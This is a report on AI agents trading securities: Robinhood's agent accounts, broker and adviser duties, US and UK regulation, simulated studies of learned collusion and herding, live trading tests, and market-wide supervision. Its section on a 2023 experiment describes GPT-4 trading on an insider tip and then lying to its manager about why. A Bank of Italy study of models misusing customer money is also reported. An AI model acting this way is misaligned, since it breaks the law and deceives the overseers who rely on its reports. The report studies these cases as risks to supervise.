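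Robinhood has a financial interest in how agents trade, because it charges no commission on shares and instead receives payments from the trading firms it sends customers' orders to. The Information notes that these firms might pay less for agents' orders if agents react to news faster than people do. Robinhood could still earn more overall if agents trade more often.

### Who owes the customer a duty?

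American law imposes lighter duties on a broker that carries out a customer's own decisions than on an adviser that makes the decisions. An adviser owes a fiduciary duty. A broker that recommends a trade must follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, which requires it to act in the customer's best interest when it makes the recommendation. A self-directed broker recommends nothing, so it does not have that duty, but it must still seek the best available terms for each order, keep records, protect customers' data and supervise its staff.

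Robinhood classifies the agent's account as self-directed. Roberts reports that the company compares following an agent to asking the internet or a friend. But Robinhood also owns a registered adviser whose automated service manages portfolios for a fee and had more than 285,000 customers in April. Customers can let software pick their investments through either an agent or this service, but in the company's view it owes a fiduciary duty only to those who use the service.

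The comparison with a friend is fairly convincing for an outside agent that the customer chose and set up. It is weaker for Robinhood's in-app agent, because the company selects the models, supplies the data and tools, and runs the interface. Regulators judge whether a broker has made a recommendation partly by whether a message urges a particular trade and how closely it fits the individual customer. An agent that reads a customer's portfolio and proposes selling one stock to buy another meets both tests.

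The dispute would then be over who made the recommendation. In the employee-testing terms, Robinhood attributes the output to the outside company's language model and says it does not endorse that output. This may not be enough to avoid responsibility, because under FINRA's guidance on outside content, a broker can be responsible for material it helped prepare as well as material it endorsed.

Robinhood's position is harder to defend when a customer turns off approvals. The SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account is generally acting as an adviser. If regulators treated the agent's choices as Robinhood's, turning off approvals could give Robinhood that discretion.

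The AI developer might owe duties as well. The Investment Advisers Act covers people in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they sell a general-purpose tool and that the customer sets the strategy. The Act exempts publishers of impersonal advice, such as newsletters, but a trade chosen to fit one person's holdings is not impersonal. A developer that advertised its agent as a stock picker would have a much weaker defence than one whose customers happened to use its agent that way.

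For now, the customer bears most of the risk. Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for trading losses, and the terms for employee testing also make the tester responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, intended or not. Spoofing cases normally require proof of intent, but if an agent discovered that placing and cancelling large orders was profitable, regulators might find no person who meant to mislead anyone.

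A contract can assign a loss to Robinhood or the customer, but it cannot release a broker from securities law, which voids such waivers. The courts may take years to clarify how this applies to AI agents. Robinhood's customer agreement requires disputes to go to arbitration, and arbitrators often give no reasons for their decisions.

### American regulators and the House letter

In January 2026 Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* what brokers had told the organisation about their use of agents. The article identifies six types of agent, including ones that devise and execute trading strategies. The risks it describes include general-purpose agents that know too little about the industry and badly designed rewards that lead an agent to act against investors' interests. The article creates no new requirements, and it concerns agents that brokers use in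 their own business. A customer's agent is neither the broker's tool nor its employee, so the usual rules on supervision don't obviously cover it.

A rule that the SEC proposed in 2023 might have helped. It would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest when they used predictive technology to interact with investors. For example, a broker that earns money from every order has a conflict if its app learns which messages make people trade more. Firms complained that the definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule could well have applied to the agent in Robinhood's app, though probably not to an outside agent that the customer had chosen.

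On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats asked SEC chair Paul Atkins to return to the subject. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026), repeats much of Robinhood's disclaimer without naming the company. Its 13 questions cover these points:

- **Approval and safeguards (questions 1, 2, 3 and 5).** Did the SEC consult the brokers and AI companies, or formally approve the launch? Does it require or recommend protections such as limits on deposits and order sizes?
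- **Legal duties (4, 6, 7 and 8).** What is the developer liable for, and when must it register? Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's obligations? Must the agent or its provider act in the customer's best interest?
- **Models and data (9, 10 and 12).** Has the SEC analysed whether particular models can comply with securities law? What may developers do with customers' data? Has the SEC assessed the risk that agents will act on invented facts, rumours or planted instructions?
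- **Markets and new laws (11 and 13).** Could agents with similar training cause herding? Does the SEC need new powers from Congress?

The question about the broker's obligations matters most. If the SEC decided that these obligations don't change, it would still have to explain how a broker can supervise trading by a system it can't inspect. If it decided that they are reduced, brokers would have an incentive to present more of their services as the customer's own agent. The letter asked for written answers by 31 July, but its signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel the SEC to reply.

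### Britain's named executives

The day after the House letter, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi, set out a different approach in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026). Rathi expects agents to move from supporting financial decisions to carrying out transactions. Rathi wants accountability to remain clear and human oversight to be part of the design, but thinks legislation "will never keep up" with the technology. The FCA therefore relies mainly on its existing broad rules.

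One of these is the Senior Managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a firm's business, as set out in a written statement of each executive's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can fine or ban that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. At a British broker that opened its accounts to agents, the executive responsible would need to be able to show what testing and limits the firm had considered.

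The other is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. It applies even when a firm gives no advice. A broker that publishes a list of ways agents can go wrong would find it hard to argue that those failures were unforeseeable. But the duty does not require firms to protect customers from every risk they understood and accepted.

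Neither rule applies to AI companies that the FCA does not regulate. In *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA by one of its executive directors, Mills (2026) recommends adapting the boundary of regulation and helping to develop trusted protocols for agents, but otherwise considers the framework sound. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman says it expects the FCA to clarify how the two rules apply to autonomous AI. The FCA has promised to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

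For the review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 British adults in April. It asked how likely they would be to use AI for their finances at three levels of autonomy:

| What the AI does | Would definitely or probably use it |
|---|---|
| Makes recommendations | 36% |
| Acts, but asks permission each time | 30% |
| Acts by itself within preset instructions or goals | 20% |

The 20% figure measures interest in a hypothetical product, and real uptake may be much lower. After four months, about 0.5% of Robinhood customers had opened an account for an agent, though opening one took some technical skill until the end of that period.

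Some 67% of people in the survey worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong, but only about two in five could correctly identify how well protected they were when using general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. A focus-group member wondered whether customers would find they had "signed this secret waiver". Robinhood discloses its waiver, but customers can easily scroll past it.

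The people most willing to delegate may also be the least careful. Mills classed 19% of adults as confident with AI and uncritical of its output, and another 7% as uncritical but not confident. These groups were more open to autonomous services. A broker therefore can't assume that customers who turn off approvals are best able to monitor an agent.

Mills argues that customers can challenge an agent's decision only if they notice the problem, the firm has records, somebody can explain the decision, and there is a clear way to complain. Under Robinhood's employee-testing terms, the agent does not pass on complaints typed into its chat, so a tester who complained to the agent about a bad trade would not have reached anyone at the company.

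### Is a separate account enough?

A separate account limits the damage a bad agent can do, even if no one predicted how it would fail. If a customer deposits $500 and the agent uses it to buy ordinary shares, the customer can lose at most $500, whether the agent misreads an instruction, acts on false information or chooses badly.

The strongest argument for the product is that an official channel is safer than the likely alternative, in which customers give an agent their password and let it operate the website with access to all their money. Some banks have restricted outside agents' access to accounts. This protects customers who accept the restriction, but those who want an agent to trade for them will probably find a way. Robinhood's connection confines the agent's trading to one account, and the customer can disconnect the agent without changing a password.

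The cap on losses has exceptions, though. Robinhood warns that some options strategies can lose more than the customer invested, and borrowing to trade can do the same. A cap also gives little protection to customers who keep adding money. Robinhood could strengthen the cap by barring agents from trades with open-ended losses and setting a default daily spending limit that customers can change.

The weakest part of the design is its reliance on one person to watch a fast system. Citigroup had two professional monitoring teams, and neither stopped the mistaken sale. A Robinhood customer follows the agent through phone notifications, and may well mute them if it trades 40 times a day. In practice, the customer would then no longer be monitoring the agent.

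A cap on each account also doesn't limit what many agents do together. Suppose 1% of the 150,000 customers have agents that read the same false story about a small company, and each agent buys $500 of its shares. Each customer would see only their own order, but the 1,500 orders would total $750,000, enough to push up the price of a stock that normally trades $2 million a day. Whoever planted the story could then sell to the agents at the higher price.

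Robinhood could see all 1,500. It says it doesn't monitor the agents, but brokers still have to watch for manipulative trading, and it would be sensible to check for many agents suddenly buying one small company's stock. The accounts are probably too few to move the whole American market. That could change if millions of customers adopt agents built on the same few models and those agents tend to make the same trades. Researchers have begun to test in simulated markets whether they do.

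## Experiments with AI traders: collusion, herding and insider dealing

AI agents that trade in the same market could harm other investors even if each one stays within its limits. They might copy one another, all make the same mistake at once, or learn not to compete. There is little evidence from real markets so far, because few agents trade and outsiders can't tell which orders are theirs. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers control what each trader knows and can record every decision.

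### Why two traders gain by holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with two AI traders. Each round has a new asset, and both AI traders know exactly what it will be worth when the round ends. A third trader places random orders, and a group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the AI traders' and the third trader's orders, without knowing who placed which.

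Suppose a share is usually worth $100, but the two informed traders know that this one will pay $112. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent.

| | Trader 1 buys | Trader 2 buys | Price | Trader 1's profit | Trader 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Trader 1 breaks ranks | 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

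If both traders hold back, each earns 12.5% more than if they compete, but either could earn even more by buying extra shares while the other holds back. Two traders who care only about the current round therefore end up competing. In the researchers' main setting, perfect cooperation could also raise profits by at most about 12.5%. The AI traders got about three quarters of that gain, earning around 10% more than they would have by competing. The investors who ignored the news bore almost all of the cost.

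### How the programs learn

The traders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that have paid well. In the version called Q-learning, the program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each order size in each situation. A situation here consisted of the last round's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, ten possible values for each asset and 15 order sizes, each table had 46,500 entries. The program updates one of them after every round:

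new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

If the old estimate and the best next estimate are both $32,000, a profit of $2,025 raises the entry by only $4.25, so learning is slow. The program starts by placing mostly random orders and gradually shifts to the order size with the highest estimate. It has no information about who else is trading, and it cannot send messages.

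The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They ran each one until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

### Punishment and shared caution

When random orders were small, the last price was a fairly good sign of whether both programs had held back. The programs learned to keep their orders small after a moderate price move and to trade aggressively after a large one. In the example above, trader 1 earns an extra $225 by trading aggressively while the other trader holds back. If both traders then compete for two rounds, trader 1 loses $200 in each, so it loses more than it gained.

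Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an outside order that moved the price. An order equal to 0.25% of a trader's usual size had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next round, which faded in the round after that. The programs were punishing each other although neither had stopped colluding. When the researchers withheld the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that punishment sustained it.

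When random orders were large, the price revealed too little for punishment to work, but the programs still earned more than the competitive profit because both made the same learning error. If an order size did badly by chance, a program stopped using it and never corrected its low estimate, whereas a size that did well by chance was tried again until the estimate became more accurate. Bad luck affects large orders more in a noisy market, so both programs rejected too many of them and settled on small ones. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, the other did not react.

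The researchers call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less accurate and trading more expensive for everyone else.

### Is it collusion if nobody agreed?

Antitrust enforcers usually look for communication or evidence of shared intent. An investigator examining these programs would find neither messages nor instructions to cooperate. Staff at both firms could truthfully say they had told their program to maximise its own profit.

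Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the traders neither made a secret agreement nor intended any wrongdoing. Brown is right about the word's everyday meaning. Dou and colleagues also concede that the shared learning error may not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research on pricing algorithms. But whatever the behavior is called, anyone who sells to the two traders in the example loses $2 a share, getting $106 instead of $108.

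It would be hard to write a rule against the behaviour. Funds lawfully keep their orders small to limit market impact, and a trader doing this looks much like one that has learned not to compete. The EU's market abuse rules depend less on intent than American law does, because they also cover trading that holds a price at an artificial level. It is doubtful that buying too few shares does that.

A regulator could look for punishment by running firms' programs together in a simulator and disturbing the price, as the researchers did. This test would not detect shared caution, which involves no reaction to the other trader. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory might prevent punishment but make the learning error worse.

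### Could this happen in a real market?

Dou and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept. Its two AI traders knew the asset's value exactly, while real funds have many competitors and uncertain forecasts. Raising the number of AI traders to as many as nine generally reduced the extra profit.

Learning time is another obstacle. At one round per second during trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years, and the market would change long before then. Newer algorithms can learn much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that two programs setting shop prices could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, or about two trading days at the same pace. However, demand in that market had no randomness, and the programs learned punishments strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable in just 36% of simulations.

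Funds often train such programs in a simulator before using them with real money, which avoids years of costly mistakes. Programs that two firms train separately would have little chance to learn how to punish each other. Both could still become too cautious, since a program can learn to be too cautious when trained alone.

In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong extended the result to competing market makers that used a more advanced form of reinforcement learning. The gap between the market makers' buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level. None of these experiments used real orders, so they show that learned collusion is possible but not how common it is.

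### Language models in a herding experiment

A trader can herd without learning to cooperate, by ignoring its own information and copying others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, who work for the Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models do this. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals and published in 2009.

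The asset in the experiment is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white for a high value or blue for a low one, that is right 70% of the time. Traders can also see earlier trades. Before seeing their signal, they must say what they would do for each colour, so the researchers can tell when a trader would ignore the signal.

In one version, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed, the price already reflects past trades, and traders always do best by following the signal. In the other, the value changes only 15% of the time. The informed traders know when it has, but the market maker does not and adjusts the price too slowly, so copying earlier traders can be profitable.

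Hansen and Lee used Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two of Anthropic's Claude models. The table gives the average for the four models beside the human results.

| Decision | People, change certain | AI, change certain | People, change uncertain | AI, change uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
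| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Of which, copying the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models herded less than the professionals, partly because they overlooked useful evidence. In one session the earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 calculated an expected value of 30 from its blue signal alone and decided to sell. But each purchase suggests that another trader had a white signal, which is 7/3 times as likely if the asset is worth 100 as if it is worth 0. The sale and Claude's own blue signal cancel two of the four purchases. This leaves the odds of a high value at (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which makes the asset worth about 84. The researchers' exact figure, which allows for a few uninformed trades, is 83, so selling at 62 would lose about 21 on average.

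This kind of mistake can affect market prices as well as one trader's profit. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) points out that if AI agents can't work out from others' orders what they know, prices may drift away from an asset's real value.

A firm that wanted higher profits would probably try to correct the mistake. In an updated version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave the models a few lines of guidance on making the most profitable decision. The models had never herded without this guidance, but with it they copied the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from about 4 to 15. Those sessions happened to offer more chances to profit from copying, which explains some of the increase.

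Another variation changed only the colours, which should not affect a trader who simply calculates the odds. With green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded against both signals.

The result may not apply to real markets for other reasons too. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the paper at a Dallas Fed conference, Liu notes that almost all the information available to AI is public. The experiment gave each model a private signal, so it is unclear what would count as ignoring private information in practice. Liu also asks whether the people who train models might have taught them not to herd. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic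 Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents copy one another more when markets are under stress.

### Trading alike without copying

Agents can make the same trade at the same time without copying one another. Suppose 1,000 funds each buy or sell $1 million of shares based on a forecast that is right 70% of the time. If the forecasts are independent, about 700 funds trade in the right direction and 300 in the wrong one, so the correct trades more than offset the mistakes. If all the funds use the same model, 30% of the time they place $1 billion of orders in the wrong direction. None of them has copied another, so Hansen and Lee's test would record no herding.

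If half of the funds share a model and it is wrong, those 500 funds and about 150 of the others trade in the wrong direction, a majority of 650 to 350. With these numbers, most funds will be wrong whenever the shared model is wrong, as long as at least 29% of them use it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a market can produce good prices from naive traders only if their errors are independent.

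Experiments suggest that language models' errors are not fully independent. Hansen and Lee cite research in which the models' answers varied less than people's. In a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira, language models trading in a simulated stock market kept to the strategy in their instructions even when it lost money. Many customers who give similar instructions could therefore end up with similar trades.

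Agents' behaviour also depends on who else is in the market. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), leading models that had traded on an asset's underlying value began to follow price trends when the other traders were following them. This could inflate a bubble just as well as ignoring a private signal could, though the two behaviours are different.

Shared models might sometimes make people less likely to follow the crowd. *AI Information Cascades*, a theoretical paper, argues that people who see many others make the same choice may suspect that they all consulted the same AI. A rational observer would treat the crowd's choice as weaker evidence and rely more on their own information. This helps only if people know how widely others use the model, which even regulators often don't know at present.

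### The 2023 insider-trading experiment

In November 2023 Apollo Research published an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a portfolio for an imaginary firm. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put the model under pressure with a message from its manager, saying that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and with failed searches for promising trades. A colleague then mentioned a merger that had not yet been announced. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, which means trading on important information that the public doesn't have.

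In most runs GPT-4 bought the shares anyway. It then told its manager that it had based the purchase on market trends, and it usually denied having had inside information when the manager asked. The researchers knew this was false because they could read the model's reasoning from before it acted. Removing some of the pressure made the behaviour less common, as did explicitly forbidding insider trading, though the ban did not eliminate it.

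The case soon became a standard warning. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a talk for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Danielsson (2025) describes an AI that was told to obey all securities laws and maximise profits, then broke the law and lied. This slightly oversimplifies the experiment. In the main version, the model had learned of management's disapproval from a message and had no general order to obey the law.

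A firm can't infer from the experiment how often a current model would do the same. Later research suggests that the rate varies a lot between models. In 2024, Bank of Italy researchers asked several models to play the head of a financial firm and decide whether to use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. Some models were much more likely than others to misuse the money, and the prospect of higher profits made misuse more likely.

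Firms therefore need to test the model they plan to use, preferably with a scenario they write themselves. The 2023 experiment is so well known that newer models' training data probably includes accounts of it, so passing that test would prove little.

An agent's own report is also a poor basis for supervision. The false explanation in the experiment was believable, and a purchase of ordinary size would have passed a broker's pre-trade controls. Banks keep restricted lists of companies whose shares their staff may not trade, and software can block an agent's orders in those shares whatever reason it gives. A restricted list would not have stopped this trade, because only the agent and the colleague knew about the tip. To catch such a trade, compliance staff would have to search the messages that reach the agent and compare them with its trades.

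### Can AI agents trade profitably?

Tests on old prices tend to overstate how well language models trade. The training data of a model trained on text from 2024 may include which shares did well in 2023, so the model can pick those winners without having to predict them. Researchers call this contamination. Ignoring trading costs can be just as misleading. A strategy that gains 0.05% a day appears to earn 12.5% over 250 trading days, but if each day's trading costs 0.06%, it loses 2.5%.

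*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems built on language models. Only 47 of the studies reported trading costs, and 50 reported keeping the test period separate from earlier data. Many of the impressive returns in this literature therefore deserve little weight.

Several projects in 2025 used live prices or prices too recent for the models to have seen in training. In StockBench, agents traded shares in large American companies over four months from March 2025. Most struggled to beat simply buying and holding the shares, although a few earned more with smaller losses along the way. LiveTradeBench followed 21 models for 50 days and found that models that people rated highly in general conversation did not necessarily trade better.

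In the most publicised test, which began in October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. After two and a half weeks, the six had together lost more than a quarter of their money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, but the other four had lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 had lost the most.

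The ranking could easily be luck. The models could borrow to make larger bets, and if an account's value typically moves by 10% a day, its return over 17 days has a standard deviation of about 41%. Even in calmer markets, it takes years to prove skill. If an agent beats the market by 5% a year on average, and the difference between its return and the market's has an annual volatility of 10%, it would take about 16 years for the average gain to reach two standard errors.

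The poor results also come from models that are at least a year old, so they are not good evidence of what current models can do. Running an agent live is still worthwhile because it reveals practical faults that tests on historical prices miss, as Zhang (2026) found in *AllPath* with a simulated-money account.

Professionals may get more out of generative AI. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites a finding that hedge funds using it earn 2% to 4% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than those that don't. However, these funds may also be better run in other ways, and most probably use AI for research and leave trading decisions to people.

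### Watching the whole market

A fund can test its own model, but it can't find out how many competitors use the same one. Only an authority that collects information from many firms could find that out. Bank of England staff warned in a 2023 blog post that if several firms traded with opaque models, neither the firms nor their supervisors could easily predict the effect on markets, according to Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023).

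The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the largest economies, listed similar models and dependence on a few suppliers among its main concerns in November 2024. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes the FSB's admission that authorities had too little consistent data on who uses AI, and knew even less about lightly regulated firms. Hedge funds and trading firms are often lightly regulated, so authorities know least where AI is closest to the trading decision. In October 2025 the FSB suggested indicators that authorities could track, including how critical a supplier's service is and how easily firms could replace it.

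In an April 2025 analysis, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then all sell at once. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The model could learn this without being programmed to, just as the AI traders in the collusion experiment learned to punish.

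One response is to supervise suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud providers, as critical to the financial sector, which puts them under direct oversight. Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but the Treasury must first designate each company. This oversight mainly aims to keep services running, so it would help if a supplier's model went offline, but not if the model gave many funds the same bad forecast.

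In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British authorities for waiting to see what happened. It called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI and urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud suppliers.

A stress test of this kind would have to add up firms' reactions. Suppose supervisors tell ten firms that share prices have fallen 5%, and each replies that its systems would sell another $200 million. If every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 2%, the $2 billion total lowers them by another 4%. Each firm sees only its own order, which would lower prices by 0.4%. The supervisors then ask what the firms would do after a 9% fall, and repeat the exercise until the selling stops.

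The Bank of England completed a similar exercise with about 50 firms in 2024, though it did not focus on AI. Some investment funds turned out to be counting on loans that banks said they would not make in a crisis. A test for AI would be harder because a risk manager can't reliably predict what an agent would do. The firm would instead have to run the agent many times, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

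Supervisors also use AI to watch markets. FINRA, for example, uses machine learning to look for manipulation across US exchanges, and since the 2010 flash crash regulators have built a database that lets them trace orders from one firm to another. Such systems are good at finding patterns that resemble known offences such as spoofing. Collusion learned by AI traders would be harder to detect, because its main sign is that prices move too little when news arrives.

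European firms must already report which of their algorithms made each investment decision, but each firm uses its own codes. A regulator can see that fund A used algorithm 17 and fund B used algorithm 4, but not whether both rely on the same language model. Adding the name and version of the underlying model would be a small change to the report and would let supervisors check whether funds that share a model trade alike.
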